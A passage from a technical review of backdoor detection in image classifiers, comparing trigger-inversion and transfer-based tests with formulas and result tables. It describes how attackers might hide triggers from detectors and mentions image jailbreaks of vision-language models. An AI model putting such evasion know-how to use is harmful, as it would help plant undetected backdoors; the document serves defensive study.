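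Similarity can also matter within one family of networks. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* found that targeted perturbations transferred better from a ResNet152 to a ResNet50 than to the weaker ResNet18, so a small, weak reference network isn't necessarily easier to fool.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images with their correct labels, makes the network much harder to fool with perturbations from an ordinary network. Early results suggested otherwise. Tramèr and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training that predates the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and the distance between the two networks' boundaries in the adversarial direction grew only from 0.32 to 0.63. This was too small to prevent perturbations of length 5 from transferring.

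In the 2026 benchmark, every targeted attack except OPS had a success rate of at most 0.3% on the adversarially trained network. L2T reached 0.2%, while OPS reached 45.2%. OPS also did better on all five defended networks than on any ordinary network apart from the source. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

The untargeted rates look very different, but they include ordinary errors. The benchmark counts every image with a wrong label as a success, even if the network would have misclassified it anyway. Most attacks succeeded by this measure on 40% to 50% of the images against the adversarially trained network, and even a simple ten-step attack reached 39.7%, more than the 36.5% it achieved on VGG-16. Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on clean images, so ordinary errors probably account for much of the 40%.

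In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), adversarially trained networks correctly classified 57.3% of clean images from 100 ImageNet classes. PGD perturbations with a limit of 8 levels per pixel reduced this only to 56.8% when they came from ordinary networks, but to 42.9% when they came from other adversarially trained networks.

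Adversarially trained networks resist transferred perturbations partly because the perturbations come from a different kind of network. An adversarially trained reference would be poor for testing an ordinary suspect, because almost any targeted noise would fail on the reference and so look like a trigger. If the supplier trained the suspect adversarially, the defender should probably train the reference the same way.

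### Different starting weights and different data

Perturbations transfer most easily between networks with the same design and training data. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network label them all as another chosen class. The perturbations worked about as often on the networks left out of the search as on those used in it, or slightly less often. Using more networks in the search, up to seven, made no clear difference.

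This experiment is closer to trigger inversion than most transfer experiments are, because the perturbation is universal and targeted. But the pattern only had to work on one class of image, and the size limits were generous, from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit allows a change of 64 levels out of 255. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD perturbations, made separately for each image with a limit of 8 levels, transferred between ResNet18s at a targeted rate of 52.1%. For two closely matched networks, a rate above one half therefore seems plausible for an ordinary search, but it may be lower for small patches.

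There is less evidence on networks trained on different data. Ilyas and colleagues mention transfer between networks with independently sampled training sets as an established finding, but those sets come from the same source. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that targeted perturbations transferred from ImageNet networks to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data the researchers did not know and whose labels were very different from ImageNet's. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) describes targeted attacks that can be effective even when the two networks have no labels in common.

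These two papers show that targeted perturbations can transfer between networks trained on different data. Both used methods designed to achieve this, so they don't show how often an ordinary perturbation would transfer between such networks. If transfer comes from shared features, it should become less common as the datasets diverge. A buyer whose reference network was trained on different data should therefore expect more adversarial noise to fail on it, but nobody seems to have measured how much more for patterns found by trigger inversion.

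The training procedure also matters, even when the design is the same. Wang and colleagues note that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and are more robust than the older ones. A reference test could therefore give different results depending on which version of the weights is downloaded.

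### Perturbation size

Larger perturbations usually transfer more often. In the first-order formula, $g$'s loss rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so a longer step can compensate for poorly aligned gradients. If the two gradients have the same length and the cosine is 0.25, a perturbation must be four times as long to raise $g$'s loss as much as the original raises $f$'s. Tramèr and colleagues' boundary measurements also support this.

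The effect is limited because the linear approximation fails for large changes. Gupta and colleagues found that raising the size limit made perturbations stronger on the networks used to find them but did not improve transfer, possibly because even their smallest limit was large.

The same limit also has different effects on different datasets. Yu and colleagues applied PGD perturbations of up to 8 levels to ordinary networks. Average accuracy across several designs fell from 94.3% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 80.8% to 45.5% on the ImageNet subset. The rates in the 2026 benchmark come from a limit of 16 levels, so a defender who searches within 8 levels or fewer should expect lower rates.

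### Overfitting to the source network

A longer search, or one that follows $f$'s gradient more closely, may produce a perturbation that works better on $f$ but worse on other networks. Wang and colleagues' results for untargeted attacks show this clearly.

| Search on the ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
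| Ten small steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |

Taking ten small steps instead of one large step doubles the success rate on the source network, a ResNet-50, but lowers it on the other two networks. The small steps fit the perturbation to details of the ResNet-50 that the others don't share. Momentum, which blends each step with the previous ones, reduces this overfitting.

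MEF looks for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly. These perturbations depend less on the exact position of the source network's decision boundary, so they are more likely to work on a network whose boundary is slightly shifted. Many other successful methods do something similar by averaging gradients over nearby or transformed versions of the image.

A search can also overfit to several networks at once. When Wang and colleagues used the simplest method for attacking several convolutional networks together, the untargeted perturbations fooled the four transformers at rates between 32.2% and 67.5%. The targeted perturbations from the same method succeeded at rates of at least 98.9% on three of the convolutional networks but no more than 0.9% on any transformer. Other methods of this kind did much better, but a defender can't assume that a pattern that fools three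 or four networks will fool another.

It isn't clear which of these searches is most like trigger inversion. Inversion optimises one pattern over many images, which may prevent some overfitting, as averaging over altered versions of an image does. But it usually runs for many steps and penalises size, which probably both reduce transfer. The benchmark measures faint changes to whole images, not small patches or masks, so its rates can't simply replace $\tau$ in the earlier calculation. The CIFAR-10 patterns that Tao, Wang and colleagues tried on other network designs are closer to what a defender would find, but the researchers had optimised each pattern on three networks.

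### Attacks on internal representations

Some adversarial perturbations change a network's internal values instead of its input pixels. Gupta and colleagues argue that these should rarely transfer, because two networks can compute the same answers from very different internal representations.

They show this with two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an image into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and multiplies these by weights $w$ to get its score. The second uses the same numbers after a rotation and adjusts its weights to match. Any change to the pixels has exactly the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds the best perturbation for the first network's internal numbers to those of the second, the share of the effect that remains is

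$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $Q$ is the matrix that represents the rotation. This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated version. For a random rotation, its average is 0 and its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 512 internal numbers, only about 3.5% of the effect remains, and half the time it is in the wrong direction.

The experiment with ten ResNet18s gave a similar result. The perturbations Gupta and colleagues found at a hidden layer fooled the source networks but had much less effect on the others. Perturbations at the first layer transferred best, possibly because the networks' representations hadn't yet diverged much.

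Gupta and colleagues use this distinction to explain why adversarial images unexpectedly failed to transfer between vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues searched for images that would make such models comply with harmful requests. According to Gupta and colleagues, the images worked on the models used in the search but had little or no effect on others, even when the search used eight different models. Another team independently reported the same failure. Schaeffer is also a coauthor of Gupta's explanation.

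Gupta and colleagues studied vision-language models in which an adapter converts the image into the internal format of a language model. They therefore treat text as the true input and the image as closer to a change in the internal representation. They found no pair of models with similar representations of images just after the adapter. When they optimised a perturbation at that point against the language model alone, it did transfer. Adversarial text also transferred to new vision-language models, but its success rate varied from 0% to 100%.

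It is a stretch to call an image an internal representation, since the same researchers count pixels as input when they study classifiers. They have stronger evidence that alignment between representations matters. They fine-tuned one language model in several ways to obtain 13 versions, whose internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. Internal perturbations consistently transferred among these versions. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05, and internal perturbations mostly failed to transfer.

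Most trigger inversion methods change pixels, so this problem doesn't affect them directly. But a defender who searches for a trigger in a hidden layer can't expect an independent reference network to respond to the result, whether or not it is a trigger. A fine-tuned copy of the suspect network is a better reference in this case, provided fine-tuning hasn't changed its representations too much.

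### A network trained to respond to a trigger

Training a network to respond to a fixed pattern can also reduce transfer. Yu and colleagues train a network to classify images correctly if they contain a trigger and guess at random otherwise. The deployed network adds the trigger to every input, so it works like an ordinary classifier for users. The trigger produces correct answers instead of an attacker's label, so the network isn't poisoned.

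The simplest version of the defence uses a random trigger pattern that shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount. A second version optimises the trigger along with the network's weights. Networks with either version resisted perturbations crafted on ordinary networks much better than undefended networks did. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when PGD may change each pixel by up to 8 levels, averaged over five network designs.

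| Network under attack | Clean images | Perturbations from ordinary networks | Perturbations from networks trained the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.3% | 82.2% | 61.9% |
| Fixed trigger of 16 levels | 93.1% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
| Learned trigger | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.6% |

The learned trigger protects better than adversarial training against perturbations made on ordinary networks, and it reduces accuracy on clean images much less. Its advantage in protection disappears when the attacker trains the source network the same way as the target. A good part of the resistance therefore comes from the two networks being trained differently, as it does for adversarially trained networks.

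Yu and colleagues explain the effect with gradients. Removing the trigger takes the network from correct answers to random guesses, so some direction raises its loss quickly for every image. Perturbations computed on ordinary networks rarely point in that direction. When the researchers subtracted the trigger but reversed the change for a small share of the pixel values, the attack quickly lost its effect.

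They also derive a limit on the damage. Suppose there are $C$ classes and the trigger changes each input value by $\varepsilon_t$. The average loss must fall from $\ln C$, the loss of a random guess, to almost 0 when the network adds the trigger. If the loss changes linearly in between and the average gradient points directly against the trigger, the absolute values of the average gradient add up to $\ln C/\varepsilon_t$. A perturbation that changes each input value by at most $\varepsilon$ can then raise the average loss by no more than

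$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_t}\ln C$$

With ten classes, a trigger of 64 levels and perturbations of 8 levels, the limit is about 0.29, compared with 2.30 for a random guess.

The formula doesn't predict the results well. For a trigger of 8 levels, it allows the loss to rise to that of a random guess, but accuracy under PGD was still 69.6%. Enlarging the trigger from 16 to 64 levels should reduce the maximum damage by three quarters, yet accuracy hardly changed (75.3% and 74.7%). The derivation also assumes that the perturbation is the same for every image, which is true of a universal perturbation, but PGD computes a new one for each image.

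These results seem to conflict with those of Fares and Nandakumar, who found that perturbations from a clean reference fool poisoned networks more easily than clean networks. But the two kinds of training have different aims. Backdoor training makes a network give the wrong label when the trigger is present, while leaving its behaviour on clean images largely intact. Yu and colleagues' training completely changes the network's behaviour on clean images, and probably its gradients too.

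An attacker might be able to train a poisoned network so that its gradients don't align with those of clean networks. The cosine in the first-order formula is the same in both directions, so perturbations made on the poisoned network should also transfer poorly to a clean reference. The defender would then mistake ordinary adversarial perturbations for triggers, perhaps for many labels at once. Yu and colleagues tested perturbations made on their networks only against networks trained the same way, so this attack has not been demonstrated.

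## Can a suspect network be tested without a clean reference?

So far, transfer has meant that a perturbation made for one network also fools another, but perturbations can also transfer between images. A change computed for a photograph of a dog may make the same network mislabel a photograph of a truck. A defender can measure transfer between images with only the suspect network and a few clean images.

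A defender without a clean reference can test whether a pattern that works on one image also works on others. A planted trigger usually works on nearly any image because the attacker trained the network to respond to it, while an adversarial perturbation usually exploits details of one image. But some attackers use triggers that differ from image to image, and clean networks have universal perturbations that work on most images, so a pattern that works on many images is only weak evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse already requires its patterns to work on nearly all of the defender's images, so testing them on a few more would add little. Transfer between images is better evidence when the search didn't aim for it.

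### Perturbations made for a single image

Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, compute a separate untargeted perturbation for each of $n$ clean images, then add every perturbation to every image. The fool rate is the share of these $n^2$ combinations in which the label changes. The fool concentration is the largest share that changes to any single label. Write $\delta_j$ for the perturbation computed for image $x_j$:

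$$\mathrm{FR}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_j)\neq f(x_i)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{FC}=\max_k\ \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_j)=k\ \text{and}\ f(x_i)\neq k\right]$$

Suppose the three images show a shirt, a shoe and a bag, and the network has a backdoor with the target "dress". The nine combinations might give these labels:

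| Perturbation made for | Label of the shirt | Label of the shoe | Label of the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | dress | dress | bag |
| Shoe | dress | dress | dress |
| Bag | shirt | dress | coat |

Seven of the nine labels are wrong, so the fool rate is 0.78. Six of them are "dress", so the fool concentration is 0.67. In a clean network, each perturbation might fool the network only on its own image, with a different wrong label each time. The fool rate would then be 3/9, or 0.33, and the fool concentration 1/9. That 0.33 would come entirely from pairing each image with its own perturbation, which the formula also counts, and not from transfer between images. With 100 images, those pairs would add at most 0.01.

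Huster and Ekwedike tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using a version of PGD that favours changing only a few pixels.

| Trigger | Convolutional network, fool rate | Convolutional network, fool concentration | Fully connected network, fool rate | Fully connected network, fool concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
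| Checkerboard patch | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Watermark | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Three flipped pixels | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| One flipped pixel | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The poisoned networks have fool rates of 0.30 to 0.81, against 0.08 for the two clean ones. The last two triggers mirror a pixel's brightness, making dark pixels bright and bright ones dark, which no fixed perturbation can do on every image. Perturbations transferred best in the convolutional network, although one would expect them to transfer poorly in networks with these triggers. In a larger test with 40 networks, the fool concentration separated clean from poisoned ones with an AUC of 0.962.

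For the TrojAI networks, Huster and Ekwedike repeated the attack at many strengths. They also searched for triggers that resemble photo filters by optimising a small image filter instead of the pixels. The AUC was 0.87 in the first round, 0.85 in the second and 0.83 in the third, whose networks were adversarially trained. The weakest result was 0.79, for filter triggers in the third round.

However, this test still needs labelled reference networks. Huster and Ekwedike trained their detector on a quarter of the labelled TrojAI networks, which is at least 250 per round, but one clean and one poisoned network were enough for an AUC above 0.8 in every round. When the training and test networks came from different rounds, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. A defender with no labelled networks can't tell whether a fool rate of 0.3 is high, because the normal rate depends on the strength of the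 attack. A strong enough attack changes nearly all of a clean network's predictions too.

### A threshold of one half

Neural Cleanse doesn't need networks labelled as clean or backdoored, because it compares the mask sizes for the suspect network's own classes. This can't work for a network with only two classes, such as one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased. The median of two mask sizes is halfway between them, so both sizes differ from it by the same amount, which is also the MAD. The anomaly index is therefore 1/1.4826, or 0.67, for both classes, whatever the mask sizes, and can never reach the threshold of 2. Several backdoors in one network cause a similar problem, because a small mask is no longer unusual if half of the classes are targets.

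Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, judge each class separately, against a threshold that should be the same for every network. They draw two random images, $X$ and $Y$, from the same class. For $X$, they consider all perturbations that change its label and are at most $\varepsilon$ longer than the shortest one that does. If at least one of these also changes the label of $Y$, then $Y$ belongs to the transferable set of $X$, written $\mathcal{T}_\varepsilon(X)$. The expected transferability of class $i$ is the probability of this:

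$$\mathrm{ET}_i=P\left(Y\in\mathcal{T}_\varepsilon(X)\right)$$

They argue that this should be at most 1/2 in a clean network and above 1/2 if the other class is the target of a backdoor.

A flat boundary between two classes shows where the 1/2 comes from. Suppose three images of one class lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the boundary. The shortest perturbation for the farthest image has length 3 and also moves the other two across the boundary. The middle image's perturbation works on the nearest image but not on the farthest, and the nearest image's perturbation works on neither of the others. So 3 of the 6 possible transfers succeed.

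More generally, the shortest perturbation for $X$ can fool the network on $Y$ only if it is at least as long as the shortest one for $Y$. Transfer in both directions would require two equal lengths, which practically never happens. At most one direction works for each pair, so the average can't exceed 1/2. When the boundary is curved, the perturbations for different images point in different directions, and often neither transfers. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis express the balance as

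$$\mathrm{ET}_i=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that transfer succeeds in both directions and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that it fails in both. A planted trigger raises $P_{\text{both}}$. If it is short enough to count as a near-shortest perturbation for every image, all images share it and the expected transferability is 1.

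The limit of 1/2 holds in clean networks only if the search is precise, meaning that $\varepsilon$ is small. But with a perfect search, the same limit would hold in poisoned networks, where a value of 1 is guaranteed only if $\varepsilon$ is at least the length of the trigger. The test therefore depends on a search that ends near the trigger in poisoned networks without overshooting much in clean ones. In the flat-boundary example, overshooting by slightly more than 1 would raise successful transfers from 3 to 5 out of 6, and a clean network would fail the test.

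The theory supports the threshold but can't guarantee it, so the experiments matter more. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis built two-class tasks from six image datasets and used 20 clean images per class. For each image, they repeated the search from random starting points until four searches in a row had added no new image to its transferable set. They used one search for faint additive triggers and another, taken from Neural Cleanse, for patches. In the table, which totals their results across the datasets, a poisoned network counts as caught only if the test found every target class.

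| Search | Poisoned networks caught | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Additive change | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patch | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

These results are strong for a threshold that nobody tuned to the networks. But each search was run only on poisoned networks with the matching kind of trigger. A defender would have to run both searches and accept false alarms on about 10% of clean networks. All the false alarms came from the patch search, which fits the earlier finding that small universal patches are common in clean networks. A patch also hides whatever is beneath it, so its effect may depend less on the individual image.

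The method extends to more than two classes by treating all classes except the suspected target as a single class. In a small test, nine poisoned networks with one to three backdoors scored between 0.65 and 0.99, and three clean networks scored at most 0.27.

### Pairs of classes

A single trigger doesn't have to send every image to the same label. It could turn cats into dogs and ships into trucks. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, extend the idea of transfer to backdoors of this kind. Their method searches for a separate pattern for each ordered pair of classes, such as cat to dog, which makes 90 patterns for a network with ten classes. It then tries each pattern on all the other pairs. If $\delta_a$ is the pattern found for pair $a$, and pair $b$ has the source class $s_b$ and the target $t_b$, the transferability from $a$ to $b$ is

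$$T_{ab}=P\left(f(x+\delta_a)=t_b\right)\quad\text{for images } x \text{ from class } s_b$$

Suppose the pattern that makes the network classify cats as dogs also makes it classify most ships as trucks. This would be hard to explain without a shared trigger, because there is no obvious reason why adversarial noise that works for the first pair would work for the second. The evidence is weaker if both pairs have the same target, since noise that contains dog features could make the network classify both cats and ships as dogs.

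Xiang, Xiong and Li found this effect when they searched with many images. The patterns tended to pick up features of the target class, and these transferred between pairs that had no backdoor. They recommend using fewer images, but more than one, and used 10 per class when searching for additive triggers. Fewer images help because a pattern that has to work on many images is already close to a universal perturbation, so its success on further images is less surprising.

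The method next looks for a group of pairs whose patterns transfer well to one another but poorly to pairs outside the group. Even a clean network has a group that fits this description best, so a second step checks whether the group's patterns are unusually small. This step resembles the Neural Cleanse outlier test, except that the median and the MAD come only from pairs outside the group. The threshold rises with the number of those pairs, because a larger collection of normal values contains more extreme ones. With 85 pairs outside the group and an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about 3.2, compared with 2 for Neural Cleanse.

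The tests covered the usual backdoor with one target and several kinds with more than one.

| Dataset | *UMD*: poisoned networks caught | *UMD*: clean networks passed | Neural Cleanse: poisoned networks caught | Neural Cleanse: clean networks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 90% | 31% | 60% |
| German traffic signs | 91% | 90% | 42% | 90% |
| Imagenette (ten classes of photographs) | 85% | 80% | 30% | 90% |

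The low figures for Neural Cleanse are expected, since it assumes a single target for all classes. The new method's false alarm rate is more concerning because it exceeds the intended 5%, although few clean networks were tested.

Xiang, Xiong and Li also measured how much the transfer step reduces false alarms on ten clean CIFAR-10 networks. Testing pattern size alone raised ten false alarms, using transferability without the grouping step raised six, and the full method raised one. Almost any clean network evidently has some pair of classes for which a small pattern can change its prediction from one to the other, but such patterns seldom also work on a set of other pairs.

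The method caught eight of ten networks with a backdoor that affects only one pair, although such a backdoor should escape this test because its pattern has nothing to transfer to. Xiang, Xiong and Li explain that training a network to respond to a trigger in one class usually makes it respond to some extent in others. The method also caught all ten networks whose trigger differed from image to image. It caught the fewest, six of ten, when the attack added the trigger to training images without changing their labels.

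### Universal perturbations as a test

Universal Soldier and CLIP-Inspector search for universal perturbations. Clean networks have them too, so these methods have to show that the perturbation for the attacker's label is unusually small or unusually effective for its size.

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) treat a small reconstructed trigger as a sign of a backdoor. For each label, they build a universal perturbation from about 300 clean images with a targeted version of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm. They then split it into a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and refine both, penalizing large masks and visible differences from the original image. Neural Cleanse starts its search from random values, but they argue that a universal perturbation is a better starting point because it already contains traces of the backdoor.

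In one poisoned CIFAR-10 network, the final pattern for the target label had a total size of 4.49, and those for the other labels averaged 53.76. This doesn't show that universal perturbations themselves are smaller in poisoned networks, because both figures describe patterns after the refinement, which shrinks them in much the same way as Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues also say that a defender can compute the universal perturbation once and reuse it for similar networks, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. A perturbation computed on a different network can't contain traces of this network's backdoor, so the refinement would have to find the trigger by itself.

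On CIFAR-10, their method detected 98 of 100 networks with small patch triggers, compared with 93 for Neural Cleanse and 92 for TABOR, and none of the three flagged any of the 50 clean networks. When the trigger changed with the image, their method detected all 15 backdoored networks, while the other two detected none.

The method did worse on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes. It caught 25 of 30 poisoned networks and wrongly flagged 3 of 15 clean ones. The other two methods, which had the whole training set, caught all 30 poisoned networks. Xu and colleagues attribute the missed backdoors to having fewer than ten images per class. They also acknowledge that in such datasets a natural feature of a class can produce a pattern about as small as a trigger.

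*CLIP-Inspector* instead fixes the maximum size of a perturbation, at 4 levels, and measures how well one can work within that limit. The suspect network is a version of CLIP that an outside company has adapted to a customer's task by training a small add-on network, which adjusts the text that CLIP compares with each image. The defender needs 1,000 unlabelled images, which can be unrelated to the task. For each candidate label, usually 50 in total, the method searches for one perturbation that makes the network give that label to all the images. The search raises the label's score relative to the highest-scoring other label and stops after one pass through the images, about 32 steps.

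Each label $c$ then gets a score from the perturbation's attack success rate and the average loss during the search:

$$S(c)=z_{\mathrm{ASR}}(c)-z_{\mathrm{loss}}(c)$$

Here $z$ is how many standard deviations the label is from the average label in the same network. A high success rate and a low loss both raise the score. The method then standardises the scores again and reports a backdoor if the highest is at least 2.

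*CLIP-Inspector* tested one clean network and four poisoned ones for each of ten datasets. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. But 40 of the 50 networks were poisoned, so a detector that always reported a backdoor would have been right 80% of the time. *CLIP-Inspector* wrongly flagged one of the ten clean networks. Ten is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

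The results for Caltech101, a set of object photographs, show how the method deals with universal perturbations in clean networks.

| Backdoor | Success rate for the attacker's label | Highest success rate for any other label |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised faint pattern | 94.7% | 28.5% |
| Blended picture | 99.0% | 26.3% |
| Sparse faint pattern | 92.7% | 26.9% |
| Slight warping | 73.3% | 22.7% |
| None (same label, clean network) | 7.5% | 33.9% |

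Even in the clean network, one faint perturbation gave about a third of the images the same wrong label. Neural Cleanse, which doesn't limit the perturbation's size, reached 99.6% in that network for the label that had reached only 7.5% with a faint perturbation, so a high success rate alone doesn't prove a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* can tell the networks apart because ordinary universal perturbations are weak within its size limit. The short search seems to matter less, since the paper reports that running it longer made little difference. A looser limit, such as the 10 levels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed, would probably narrow the gap between the networks.

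The method's mistakes also fit this explanation. The false alarm came from a clean network for recognising types of aircraft, and the two missed backdoors were in networks for textures and satellite images. These were the three tasks on which the clean networks were least accurate with unfamiliar classes. If a network barely separates its classes, a faint perturbation can push many images from one class to another, even without a backdoor.

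An attacker who knows about the method can try to hide the trigger by training the network to respond to the exact pattern and ignore slightly altered copies. *CLIP-Inspector* still found the backdoor in eight of ten such networks. This training also reduced the trigger's average success rate from 99% to 64%.

The weakest part of the method is its fixed threshold of 2, which doesn't depend on the number of labels. If the scores of 50 clean labels followed a normal distribution, the highest would be above 2 in about two thirds of clean networks. Only one of the ten clean networks exceeded the threshold, so real scores evidently exceed it less often than that, but no argument explains why, as one does for expected transferability. *CLIP-Inspector* recommends setting the threshold with a small collection of clean and poisoned networks where possible, so a careful defender would still want reference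 networks.

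## Does restricting the search keep it away from adversarial noise?

Several methods try to keep the search from drifting toward adversarial noise by limiting it to plausible triggers. Each assumes that triggers differ from adversarial noise in a particular way: they have a compact shape, still work under random noise, use their own internal features, or resemble pictures from an image generator. The restricted search will probably miss a trigger that doesn't fit the assumption, and it won't exclude adversarial perturbations that do.

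### A compact shape

Neural Cleanse penalises the sum of the mask's values, which can be small even when the mask consists of scattered specks. Hu and colleagues (2022) therefore added a topological prior, a penalty that favours masks in one connected piece. This steers the search towards compact patches and away from noise spread over the whole image. They also added a penalty that makes repeated searches return different candidates.

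Restricting the search seems to help only a little. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) compared its own detector with eleven others on six rounds of TrojAI. The topological method's accuracy ranged from 53.6% to 74.7%, and Neural Cleanse's from 52.9% to 75.1%. One reason may be that many misleading candidates are also compact, such as the small patch that fooled the clean VGG16 network.

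### Patterns that survive random noise

SmoothInv, the method of Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, searches a smoothed version of the suspect network. Write $p(x)$ for the probabilities that the network gives to the classes. The smoothed network averages them over $N$ noisy copies of the image:

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x+\epsilon_i)$$

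where each $\epsilon_i$ is random Gaussian noise. Starting from a single clean image, SmoothInv uses PGD to find a change $\delta$ that raises the probability of the target label in $G(x+\delta)$. The Euclidean length of $\delta$ may not exceed a fixed limit, and there is no mask and no other penalty. Sun and Kolter used 40 noisy copies and 400 steps.

A perturbation that depends on the exact position of the decision boundary stops working when every pixel shifts slightly at random, so it hardly raises the output averaged over noisy copies of the image. A trigger that still works in noisy images also raises this average, so the gradient leads the search towards it.

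This smoothing can't remove all adversarial noise. In a linear network, the random shifts cancel out and the gradient stays the same, so the faint whole-image noise in the earlier linear example would remain. It can help only against perturbations that rely on irregular details of the network's output.

Sun and Kolter tested SmoothInv on four poisoned networks, with ten starting images for each. The table gives the average success rate of the recovered patterns on other images.

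| Pattern | TrojAI polygon | Coloured square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100.0% | 54.0% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
| Found by Neural Cleanse from one image | 12.2% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Found by PGD without smoothing | 36.0% | 54.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| Found by SmoothInv | 88.0% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

SmoothInv did best throughout, although its figures come from the best of eight settings for each image. On the two smallest triggers, PGD without any protection against noise also reached about 85%, so a targeted attack on a poisoned network evidently often uses the backdoor even without that protection. Smoothing mattered more for the two larger triggers.

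Two of the recovered patterns work much better than the planted trigger, so they can't be exact copies of it. The single-pixel trigger changes an image by an average length of 1.04, while the search allowed changes of length up to 5 or 10. These two patterns are presumably more effective because they make larger changes.

The position of the changes is better evidence that they use the backdoor. For the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers, SmoothInv changed the top left corner of the image, where the attacker had put them. For the nine-pixel trigger, it did so even when the search started from an all-black or all-white image. There is no obvious reason why adversarial noise would gather in that corner.

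Sun and Kolter also searched for patterns that would make the network predict labels the attacker hadn't chosen, and these barely worked on other images. But they didn't test clean networks, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. The method also works only for patches, and Sun and Kolter say it doesn't apply to warping or photo filters.

An attacker can try to train the network to ignore the trigger when noise covers the image. This lowered the nine-pixel trigger's success rate on the smoothed network to 59.6%, but SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked 88.8% of the time.

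Natural triggers may be a bigger problem. Sun and Kolter chose smoothing because the gradients of robust networks show recognisable features of the target class. The trigger is one of those features in a poisoned network, but in a clean network the search could return ordinary features of the class, such as the junco's eyes and beak that Liu and colleagues found.

### Internal features of their own

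A third group of methods examines a hidden layer. As in Ex-Ray, $\phi(x)$ is the output of that layer and $h$ is the rest of the network.

FeatureRE, the method of Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, assumes that a trigger sets certain internal features to nearly the same values whatever the image shows, and that these features alone decide the label. It searches for a mask $m$ that selects the features, together with a small neural network $F$ that adds the trigger to an image:

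$$\min_{F,m}\ L\big(h\big((1-m)\,\phi(x)+m\,t\big),\,c\big)$$

Here $t$ is the average of the selected features over the images that $F$ has altered. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the selected features must vary little from image to image, and the mask must be small. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the resulting pattern succeeds more than 80% of the time.

*UNICORN* (2023), by the same researchers, notes that a direct search tends to find general transformations that aren't specific to the backdoor. It therefore combines the supposed trigger features from one image with the remaining features of another and requires the network to still output $c$. It also learns a transformation of the image, so it can represent filters and warping as well as patches.

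A universal perturbation might also pass this test, even though nobody planted it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such a perturbation dominates the photograph it is added to. If so, the network would often give the target label no matter which other image supplied the remaining features.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the ordinary features instead, because the defender has clean images but no poisoned ones. Their method, BTI-DBF, looks for a mask whose selected features are enough to classify clean images correctly, while the remaining features give wrong answers:

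$$\min_m\ \sum_{x}\Big[L\big(h(m\,\phi(x)),y\big)-L\big(h((1-m)\,\phi(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

It then trains a generator to alter the images within a size limit. The generator must leave the selected features alone and change the others as much as possible. Neither step uses the target label, so the defender doesn't have to repeat the search for every label.

In principle, this restriction excludes perturbations that work by changing ordinary features. But everything the mask leaves out counts as a possible backdoor feature, and a clean network also has features that aren't needed to classify a few clean images.

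### Where the separation fails

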